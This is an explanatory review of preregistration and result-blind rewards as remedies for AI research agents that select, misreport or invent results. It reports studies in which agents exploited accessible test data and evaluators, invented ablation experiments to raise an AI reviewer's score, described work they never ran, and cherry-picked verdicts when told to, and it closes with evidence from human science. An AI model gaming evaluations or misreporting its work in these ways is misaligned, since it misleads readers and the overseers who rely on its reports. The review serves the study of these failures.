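# Preregistration and Result-Blind Rewards for AI Research Agents

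## What preregistration and result-blind rewards are

Preregistration means recording a study's hypothesis, methods, analysis and stopping rule (when to stop collecting data) in a fixed, dated form before anyone can know the results. Medicine and psychology adopted it because a researcher who chooses an analysis after seeing the data can find support for almost any claim. Preregistration is often paired with a result-blind reward, which depends on how good the plan was and how faithfully the researcher carried it out and reported it, and is the same whatever the experiment found. In 2026, several papers applied one or the other of these ideas to research agents, which are AI systems that plan experiments, run them and report the results with little human help.

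Unlike an ordinary research tool, an agent makes some of the decisions itself. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. The AI Scientist covers a whole project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how the system runs its experiments as a tree search, branching from earlier attempts to later ones, and then writes the entire paper, from the title to the supplementary material. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts for peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted one of the three, but the developers withdrew it under a rule they had set beforehand.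 That paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's interest in such results.

### Why research is hard to reward

Developers need a score to train such a system on, or at least to choose between versions of it. For a programming agent, they can count how many tests its code passes. For a research agent, Waks and Glocker observe in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026), the reward they want is "the science got better", and no function returns that. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) attributes the difference to how each field checks its work. A program must run and meet its specification every time somebody changes it. In much of empirical science, the check is a further experiment, such as a control or an independent replication, and more analysis cannot replace it.

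Developers therefore fall back on proxies. The simplest is task completion, meaning whether the agent finished the study and handed in a paper. Ding and colleagues point out that a finished manuscript may still rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation or a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

A benchmark score can rise without any change in the method, even though a fixed program computes it from data that the agent should not have used. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of language model and agent software on 20 tasks scored this way. They deliberately left the held-out test files accessible and told the agents not to develop methods on them. Their automated detector found agents exploiting the test data or the evaluator in 48.3% of the runs, and in 88% of the runs on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.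 The detector is a pair of language-model agents, and about 87% of its flags were correct on a set annotated by human experts. The results show that agents can easily get a high score without a good method, but they are weak evidence about what happens in a locked-down workspace, where agents cannot reach the test files.

The third stand-in is an AI judge that reads the paper, but the agent controls what the paper says. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the writing agent often made up ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes) when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data stopped this only when it also had enough real results to draw on. Judges also differ from one another. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded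 30 agent-written papers with the same prompt and rubric but a model from another company, and twice as many papers passed the integrity check.

### Selecting results and inventing them

Siow and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can produce a misleading paper. Selective reporting means leaving completed, unfavourable results out of the report or its conclusions. Result fabrication means reporting a number, or a whole experiment, that no real execution produced. A third fault falls between these two. The agent reports no false number, but it changes its method, data or hypothesis after seeing the outcome and presents the new version as the original plan.

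Preregistration directly addresses selective reporting, because a dated plan shows readers what the report should contain. It does much less to guard against fabricated results. An agent could register an excellent plan, run nothing and make up the results, and only a record of what ran, kept where the agent cannot edit it, would expose this.

Fabrication currently seems to be the smaller part of the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In the 300 runs that Siow and colleagues audited, misdescribing real work and overstating its scope or certainty made up 57.6% of violations. Neither figure directly measures selection, because a number from the wrong run may be a clerical error, and the labels do not record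 whether such errors made the paper's results look better.

The names for these selection faults come from human science. P-hacking is trying several analyses or runs and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if the researcher had held it all along. Norbert Kerr described the practice in *HARKing* (1998). *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that hindsight bias can produce it without any intent to deceive. Both practices blur the line between confirmatory analyses, which the researcher fixed before seeing the results, and exploratory ones, which the researcher chose afterward. Both also tend to hide null results, which do not show the effect the study looked for.

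Agents do not always p-hack or cherry-pick. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which seven of eleven people expected the agent to do so. Instead, the agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two cases are too few to show how common this is.

### An example with 20 tests

Why selection does so much damage is a matter of arithmetic. By convention a researcher calls a finding significant at the 5% level if data at least that extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time when there is no effect. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore gives a false positive with probability 0.05, and comes out correctly negative with probability 0.95. Now let an agent run 20 independent tests, all of effects that do not exist. The probability that every one comes out negative is 0.95^20, or about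 0.36. The probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So an agent that tests 20 worthless ideas and writes up one that appears to work will have a false positive to report about 64% of the time, and its paper will look the same as if it had tested only that idea, once.

A standard correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. If the agent uses a significance level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each test, the chance of any false positive among the 20 falls back to just under 5%. But readers can apply this correction only if they know there were 20 tests, and the paper mentions only one.

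The loss of evidence is just as large when all 20 attempts concern the same idea. A test with 80% statistical power detects an effect of the stated size 80% of the time if the effect exists. With a 5% false positive rate, one positive result from one test is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. When an agent makes 20 independent attempts and reports any success, at least one success is almost certain if the effect is real and 64% probable if it is not. The ratio drops from 16 to about 1.6, so the reported success is very weak evidence for the effect.

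Human researchers can reach similar error rates with one study instead of 20 experiments. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes a simulation that Simmons and colleagues published in 2011. It varied five ordinary choices within a single study, including which of two outcome measures to use, whether to add more observations and whether to drop one of three conditions. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

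An agent can go through such choices quickly. At ten minutes a run, 20 runs take an afternoon. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored logs from eight agent runs on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster. Those logs contained 310 experiments with a recorded result, or about 39 per agent run. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements beat the agent run's best so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of those supposed improvements. The experiments were not independent significance tests, so the formula does not strictly apply, but they give an idea of how many chances an agent has to mistake noise for success.

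### Registered plans and Registered Reports

A preregistration shows how many tests there were and which of them the researcher meant to rely on, which the finished paper leaves unclear. Maziarz cites an ideal that Wicherts and colleagues set out in 2016, in which the plan describes every step from hypothesis to final report, allows only one reading of each step and excludes any further steps. Few real plans come close to this. The ideal still allows exploration. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* explains that the aim is to make clear which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, and that many important discoveries began as exploratory analyses.

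Journals review a Registered Report in two stages, which *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) describes. At Stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, their methods and an analysis plan before they do the research. If reviewers are satisfied with the question and the rigour of the methods, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the outcome. The authors then run the study and add the results and discussion. At Stage 2, reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. The journal can still reject the paper at this point, for instance if the authors made a substantial change without the editor's approval, but not because the effect failed to appear.

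Second-stage review has a practical advantage over preregistration alone because reviewers can compare two versions of the same document. When the plan only sits in a public registry, discrepancies between plan and paper may be harder to spot, according to *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science*.

For a research agent, the counterpart of in-principle acceptance is the result-blind reward. Its opposite, a result-contingent reward, is higher when the experiment comes out a particular way. Whoever computes a result-blind reward still has to look at the results to check whether the agent reported them accurately, but two runs with equally good plans, equally faithful execution and equally accurate reports get the same reward, even if one found the effect and the other did not. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents across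 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to plan experiments, execute them and report them faithfully.

### Opportunity and motive

Preregistration limits what an agent can do unseen, and a result-blind reward changes which actions raise its score. Here, saying that an agent has a "motive" to do something means that doing it raises the score, so training or selection on that score makes it more frequent, whether or not the agent wants anything.

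The 20-test example shows how the two work. Suppose an agent earns a bonus B for a positive result and nothing for a null, and the effect does not exist. One honest test earns 0.05B on average, while running twenty tests and reporting the best one earns 0.64B, nearly 13 times as much. If the agent must register a plan, and a check catches undisclosed extra tests with probability q and cancels the bonus, the twenty tests earn (1 − q) × 0.64B. That is still more than 0.05B unless q exceeds about 0.92, assuming runs cost nothing and there is no further penalty. A result-blind reward sets B to zero, so the 19 extra tests gain the agent nothing even if no one checks for them.

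Preregistration and result-blind rewards can exist separately. A researcher can preregister a plan and then submit to a journal that prefers striking findings, so the reward still depends on the result. This is why Maziarz argues that preregistration leaves the incentives of science unchanged. A journal that accepts negative results on equal terms weakens the incentive to produce striking findings, but doesn't require a dated plan. Registered Reports combine the two, and *A qualitative analysis of stakeholder experiences with Registered Reports Funding Partnerships* treats review before the study and in-principle acceptance as the format's defining components. A large project to replicate cancer biology experiments used the format because it makes publication depend on carrying out the approved design, which, according to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*,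 minimizes the incentive to reach a specific result.

A result-blind reward alone doesn't remove the incentive to fabricate experiments, though. The agent that made up ablation studies was responding to a reviewer who had asked for more experiments but not for any particular result. An agent rewarded for completing a registered plan has the same reason to claim experiments it never ran. A reward for faithful execution is therefore only as reliable as the record of what the agent ran.

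### Origins

Maziarz dates the first trial registries to the 1960s, when they were meant to help clinicians recruit patients. Researchers realized only later that a public list of trials also shows which ones never reported results. Registration is now legally required for clinical trials. Psychology adopted the idea later, after its own problems with replication. In *Registered Reports*, an editorial for the journal *Cortex*, Chambers (2013) blamed editorial decisions based on results, which he called "the one aspect of objective enquiry that authors should never be pressured to control". He cited an anonymous survey in which 67% of researchers admitted to selectively reporting experiments that gave desirable outcomes. His format required statistical power of at least 90% and public release of the raw data and laboratory log, and it let authors add unplanned analyses if they labelled them.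 By 2022, Henderson and Chambers counted more than 300 journals that offered Registered Reports and over 700 published examples. Maziarz considers the format more effective than plain preregistration at getting null results published.

Automated systems were recording their hypotheses before today's language-model agents existed. Ding and colleagues cite the 2004 "Robot Scientist", a laboratory system for yeast genetics from a line of work that recorded hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. Most current systems no longer do this. Of the 24 runnable systems in their survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

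The proposals of 2026 differ in who registers the study. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for human researchers who use AI agents as experimental participants, with fields for the exact model, the prompts and any pilot tests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would require the agents themselves to enter each hypothesis in a structured repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models AI research and peer review as a game in which each side adapts to the other. It discusses Registered Reports as a way to change incentives, since they change what earns a commitment to publish. The paper does not assume that all exploratory research can be preregistered, and it presents the idea that such reforms could reverse the game's dynamics as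 a hypothesis that depends on the model.

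## How research agents search for and select favourable results

Preregistration for agents is worthwhile only if agents select favourable results often enough to matter. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by giving agents data with no effect in it, varying what the prompt said about the desired answer, and altering the scores of finished runs to see which one a system would keep. Some agents, without any encouragement, claimed effects that did not exist. In the clearest case of biased reporting, the agent's conclusion changed while its statistical estimates barely did.

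### False positives in data with nothing to find

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents claim a finding when there is none. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight data series that might predict them. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and log the models it tried. It then had to say whether its forecasting model would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. Liu generated the data and so knew that none of the series predicted returns in 110 of the 350 datasets. Any claim to beat the benchmark in those datasets was a false positive.

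GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a false positive result in 16% of the datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional regression test, corrected for trying nine predictors, gave a false positive in 8% of the same datasets. The agents broke no rule, because the prompt let them decide how much evidence was enough. It asked them to build a model they believed would win, but also allowed them to conclude that none would.

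Liu also checked whether the agents' low bar for claiming success helped them find real effects. In another 80 datasets, one series did predict returns, but weakly, explaining 1% of their variation. Terra claimed success in 84% of these, Opus in 74% and Sol in 57%, against 56% for the regression test. But when Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage in detecting the real predictor. Qwen did much worse than the test, claiming success almost as often without a predictor as with one.

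The commercial agents were also too confident in their models. When Opus claimed success, it gave its model a 59% chance on average of beating the benchmark over the next 360 months, but 41% of those models did. For Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%.

These false-positive rates do not show whether an agent searched too widely or accepted weak evidence from a reasonable search. The difference matters for preregistration because limiting the number of analyses does little to stop an agent from reading too much into the first one.

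### What changes the verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the search and the conclusion separately. The researchers asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts, writing a plan, running its statistical models and writing a conclusion each time. The researchers compared the estimates (the size and direction of the effect in each model) and the verdicts (whether the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis).

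Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code found support in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3. A second prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. This had almost no effect. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, and the number of runs that found support rose to 5 for Claude Code and 4 for Codex, which is within chance variation. Human teams' estimates differed slightly more, in the direction of their views. Teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, against −0.001 for neutral teams.

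The third prompt was an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code reached a supportive verdict in 18 runs, up from 2. Yet the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

Claude Code could change its verdict without changing its estimates because it already had enough favourable ones to choose from. Under the neutral prompt, it ran about 53 models per analysis, and nearly a fifth of them significantly favoured the hypothesis, so a typical run contained about ten results that an agent could cite as support. If it had p-hacked by adjusting its models until they gave the wanted answer, the whole set of estimates should have shifted. The set barely shifted, so an auditor who checked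 only the estimates would have found almost nothing wrong.

This result comes from only one agent and one research question, and the agent was following an instruction. A user who gives such an instruction knows about it, but someone who later reads the conclusion may not.

Researchers often treat this behaviour as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answer they seem to want. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues), a Stanford technical report from February 2026, uses the term in its subtitle, and *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a later paper on sycophancy in statistical analysis, cites that report. In the immigration study, however, a hint about the desired answer was not enough to change the verdicts, as it should have been if sycophancy were the whole explanation.

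In Liu's experiments, a single sentence about earlier research changed how often agents claimed success. Liu gave three commercial agents, Opus, Sol and Terra, identical datasets and told them either that earlier research pointed to a real signal, that forecasting was very unlikely to work, or nothing about earlier research. Opus claimed success in 61% of datasets after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one. The corresponding rates were 59% and 19% for Sol, and 87% and 34% for Terra.

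The two findings are compatible, because a report of earlier research is evidence and a political opinion is not. An analyst who trusts the earlier research can reasonably accept weaker support from new data. But the sentence about earlier research was sometimes false, and it also raised the number of claims in datasets that contained no signal. These datasets were also flawed, because Liu built them by resampling real returns, which created repeated sequences that some of Terra's models exploited. Even under the least favourable assumption about those runs, the two sentences produced a gap of 42 percentage points for Terra.

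### Written decision rules

A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code included one in 11 of its 20 plans. One such rule required at least four of six effects to be negative and significant. None of those 11 runs ended in a supportive verdict, compared with two of the nine runs without a rule.

Alizadeh and colleagues say supportive verdicts jumped to 18 mainly because rules were missing. When told to find support, Claude Code left the rule out of its plan in 12 runs, and at least 10 of those runs found support. It openly loosened its standard in only three runs. In one of those, it adopted a new counting rule after seeing the results.

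Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12. Of the 18 runs that found support, at most 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support. Under the neutral prompt, none did. More tellingly, ten conclusions cited a rule from the plan under the neutral prompt, but only two did when the agent was told to find support. Nothing in the experiment required the agent to follow its plan. A rule that an agent writes for itself, and that nobody compares with its conclusion, seems to give little protection when the prompt asks for a particular result.

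Liu instead put the rule in the prompt, adding a sentence that told the agents to claim success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had evaluated. The sentence did not specify which test to use. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for comparison, in case the companies had changed the models behind those names, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

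| | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Real predictor detected, no rule | Real predictor detected, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Across the three agents, the rule turned 100 false claims into correct refusals and produced no new false claims. It also made positive reports stronger evidence, as measured by the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate. Without the rule, this ratio was about 2.2 for Opus, 3 for Sol and 1.7 for Terra, compared with 7 for the regression test and 16 for the single honest test in the earlier example. With the rule, the ratio for Opus rose to about 16, though that figure rests on only three false positives.

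The rule also made the models miss real predictors, though the effect varied a great deal between models. Opus detected 45% of real predictors, slightly more than the 39% or so that a regression test with a similar false-positive rate would have detected. Sol and Terra became far too cautious, detecting 6% and 15% when a test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25%. A developer could not have predicted this from how the models behaved without the rule, so the same one-sentence rule might need testing again for every new model.

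The other option is to take the decision away from the agent. Liu's agents submitted their forecasting models, and a separate program ran these on 360 later months that the agents never saw. Liu then applied a fixed statistical test to the forecasts. The test gave false positives in at most 5% of the datasets without a signal, and it detected the real predictor in 25–28% of the commercial agents' datasets. An agent cannot select a model for its chance success on data it has never seen, so trying many models does not inflate the false-positive rate.

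This analysis was exploratory, and it has no comparison group because every agent in the study had its later months withheld. The method also needs new data that are independent of the old. In the resampled datasets, the same sequences of returns appeared in both periods, so a model that had memorised them could pass the test without having learned anything general. The lower detection rate is probably also partly due to the length of the data, since the test used 360 months and the agents had 700.

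### Keeping the best of several runs

Machine-learning researchers split their data into a training set for fitting a model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for one final measurement. If a system instead runs five versions on the test set and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Suppose all five versions have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. With 10,000 test examples, the best of the five will score about half a percentage point too high on average. With 1,000 examples, the error grows to about one and a half points, which in a competitive field can be the whole claimed improvement.

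Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select favourable results. Each system has a component that compares finished experiments and picks the one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues call this component a reward function, although it operates while the system is running and isn't used to train any model.

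The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects. In each set, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A component that followed sound practice would have chosen the same experiment both times.

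Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both picked the best experiment less often when the scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory picked it in 78.5% of 200 trials with the original scores and in 43.5% with the reversed scores. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. With the reversed scores, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, which it never did with the original scores.

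The experiment shows that test scores drive the choice, but not how much they inflate the results in the systems' papers, because reversing the scores creates a much larger conflict between validation and test results than real projects usually have. Both systems show the test scores to the component that chooses. In principle, a developer could easily fix this by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

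Luo and colleagues looked for other kinds of selection and found that neither system trained on the test data or reported only the more favourable of two measures. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of the benchmarks it chose were in the easiest group, up from 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, which a reader who saw only one paper could easily mistake for cherry-picking.

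This kind of selection is hard to detect from the paper alone. One of the experts who graded the agent papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* thought the results looked like "post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for cases in which a system had reported only its best test results. Given only the paper, the model caught 32% of these cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean projects. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

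Even the better figure, 67%, is too low to deter an agent whose reward depends on positive results. In the earlier 20-test example, the check had to succeed about 92% of the time to deter the agent. At 67%, an agent that hides the extra tests still gets about four times as much reward, on average, as one that runs a single honest test. The auditing model dates from 2025, so a newer one might do better.

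### Fabrication under pressure to finish

Agents can also invent results when they have nothing to select from. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven language models tasks that they could not complete honestly, including reports on data files that were empty or nearly empty. Removing instructions that forbade stopping or reporting failure reduced undisclosed fabrication in these missing-data tasks from 20.6% to 3.2% of runs. The models still completed the task with synthetic data in over half the runs, but they now usually disclosed it.

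The problem persists in more recent models, if a report in the business magazine Inc. Russia is right. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 15 open scientific problems to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. About 114 of the 135 papers they produced failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the model had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own, and had by far the most passes. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that most papers misreported something.

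Other agents may catch some of these errors. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that published 936 studies over 12 weeks and discussed their work in shared chat rooms. The agents often publicly retracted mistaken claims before publication. But they frequently overstated null findings when only the text of a manuscript was evaluated. Reviewers that ran the code found flaws that text-only AI reviewers had missed.

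### Prompts and rewards

None of these experiments compared agents trained under different rewards. Alizadeh and colleagues changed the wording of prompts, as did Liu, and Yang and colleagues removed instructions. Their results show how trained models respond to requests, which is useful to anyone who deploys one, but not why they respond that way.

Research agents may favour positive results for several reasons. A model may have learned to claim success because training rewarded positive results. It may have learned only to finish every task, and a report with a positive finding looks more complete. It may imitate published papers, which mostly report effects, or it may judge weak statistical evidence badly. Yang and colleagues blame training that rewards completing a task over declining it, but their experiment changed the prompt, not the training.

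The remedy depends on why an agent selects favourable results. A result-blind reward should help if the agent does so because positive findings earn a bonus. It would do little for a model that is bad at statistics unless the reward also depended on the accuracy of the conclusions. It also would not be enough for a model that has mainly learned to finish tasks by any means.

Developers could test whether rewarding positive results teaches an agent to look for lucky ones. They could train two copies of the same model, one with a bonus for positive results and one with a result-blind reward, and then count each copy's false positives on simulated data such as Liu's. The closest existing evidence is the score-reversal experiment of Luo and colleagues, in which the scores a system received determined which research it kept. But the model inside the system did not learn from these choices, so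 the experiment cannot show whether repeated rewards of that kind would have this effect.

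## What preregistration and Registered Reports changed in human science

In human science, registering a study makes little visible difference by itself. Larger differences appear when researchers must name their main outcome, file a full analysis plan or get a journal's acceptance before they have results. Almost all of the evidence compares studies that also differed in other ways, so it gives only a rough idea of the practices' own effects.

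### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which requires investigators to declare their primary and secondary outcomes.

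The trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that these declarations mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If the investigators could have chosen their primary outcome afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57%. Claude Code had similar freedom in the immigration study, where it could pick from estimates it already had.

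Maziarz cites the heart trials as evidence that registries reduced publication bias, the tendency of null results to stay unpublished. But Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them are published (97%, by an earlier count). If registration had an effect in their data, it changed which outcome investigators reported as the main one.

All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have lowered the success rate. Routine heart care improved, which left less for new treatments to add. The funding institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher competition from existing drugs as an explanation, because the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after).

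The primary outcomes also changed, but this accounts for little of the decline. By the paper's list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured an indirect sign of disease, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can often improve such a measure without preventing deaths. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share that found a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

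Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, even if its researchers had already seen data. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, and the law behind the registry dates only from 1997, so some probably registered long after they began. The study is therefore better evidence for the combined effect of declared outcomes and closer oversight than for the effect of fixing a plan at the outset.

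Studies of other registration rules have found mixed results. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites two of them. In an unpublished paper, Fang and Humphreys compared results in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration, and found no change in how results clustered around the significance cut-offs. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias in drug trials, which is the tendency of a trial to favour the company that paid for it.

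### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, registration can be studied separately from planning because the American Economic Association's registry requests only basic details of a trial and lets researchers decide whether to attach a full analysis plan. About half do. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They classified 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

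They looked for two signs of selection. The first was more results just past the 5% significance threshold than just short of it, which we would expect if researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant. The second was a statistical estimate of how many times as likely a significant result was to be published as an insignificant one, where 1 would mean that significance made no difference. Neither method can cleanly separate p-hacking by researchers from selection by journals.

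| Trials | Relative chance that a significant result was published |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Registration alone made almost no difference on either measure, but preregistered articles with a plan did better than those without one. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that was significant was about 10 percentage points lower with a plan than without one.

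That comparison is less favourable to analysis plans than it first appears. Unregistered trials scored 1.67, between the two preregistered groups, so the gap exists partly because trials registered without a plan did unusually badly. When Brodeur and colleagues directly compared articles that had a plan with unregistered ones, the difference near the threshold was no longer significant. They suggest this may reflect which researchers choose to register. Perhaps some authors register because journals expect it and omit the plan because it would constrain them, but the data cannot show that.

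The analysis of plans was also exploratory, and the groups were small. An article counted as preregistered if its authors registered before the trial ended. Only 29 articles had authors who registered before the trial began. It is also unclear which part of a plan makes a difference. Registrations that described their outcomes precisely did no better near the 5% threshold than those with vague entries such as "female empowerment".

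Randomized trials in economics had little room for improvement anyway. Earlier work with the same model put the relative chance of publication at 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a way of estimating causal effects without an experiment. A good plan might achieve more where selection is that strong.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that the correlation they found between plans and cleaner results might not hold if plans were compulsory. The plans in their sample were voluntary, and a researcher who writes a plan only because a journal requires it can write it badly.

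### Plain preregistration in psychology

Psychologists generally regard the analysis plan as part of preregistration, so preregistration ought to have more effect in psychology. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, reviews the evidence across disciplines and cites only one study that examined preregistration separately from Registered Reports. In that study, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 related studies that were not preregistered.

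The proportion of positive results was nearly the same, averaging 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Pick and colleagues mistakenly call these null results. The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with a correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference could be due to chance.

Preregistration may still have had an effect. If the positive rate in ordinary studies is 68%, the 99% confidence interval allows a rate between about 55% and 79% in preregistered studies. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. In preregistered studies, they looked up the result for each registered hypothesis. Ordinary studies often did not say clearly which hypotheses they were testing, so the researchers counted every result that was not labelled as a check or as exploratory. This probably included many minor results and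 lowered the positive rate of the ordinary studies, which could hide a real difference.

Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results among preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz reported 64% for preregistered studies and 79% for others, and Toth and colleagues reported 48% and 66%. Both included Registered Reports in the preregistered group, so some or all of the difference may have come from journals accepting those papers before the results were known.

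The preregistered studies were better designed in one respect, their sample sizes. Of the studies van den Akker and colleagues examined, 55% of the preregistered ones included a power calculation to justify their sample size, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was also larger, at 216 people versus 116. Writing a plan may make researchers think about sample size, since the usual templates include a question about it. Alternatively, researchers who want a badge may be more careful to begin with.

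### Why detail and early acceptance matter

Pick and colleagues suggest that plain preregistration shows little effect because many plans are vague and many researchers depart from them without saying so. The arithmetic of the 20-test example supports the first point. A plan that promises to measure "health outcomes" but lets researchers choose among five independent measures still allows a 23% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

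Preregistration does not stop journals from selecting papers by their results, even when researchers follow their plans exactly. Suppose every researcher does so and half of all studies come out positive. If journals publish all the positive studies and a quarter of the null ones, then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 80% of published studies will be positive. A reader who counted positive results in the journals would conclude that preregistration had failed, although it had worked in every study. Registered Reports prevent this selection because journals accept them before the results are known.

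The largest difference in psychology comes from Registered Reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), whose figures Pick and colleagues repeat, found that the first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of standard papers and 44% of Registered Reports.

The 96% rate of positive results in standard papers is suspicious whatever one thinks of Registered Reports. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, honest tests with 90% power would succeed only 90% of the time, and many studies have much less power. The count treated partly supported hypotheses as positive, which makes a high rate easier to reach, but it is hard to see how standard papers could reach 96% without someone selecting results.

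Bias may explain only part of the 52-percentage-point gap in positive results between standard papers and Registered Reports, because the two kinds of paper may test different hypotheses. Suppose 80% of the hypotheses in standard papers are true, and the studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Honest reporting would then give positive results 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65% of the time. Selection of results would account for 31 points of the gap, and differences in the hypotheses would account for the other 21.

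### Authors choose the format

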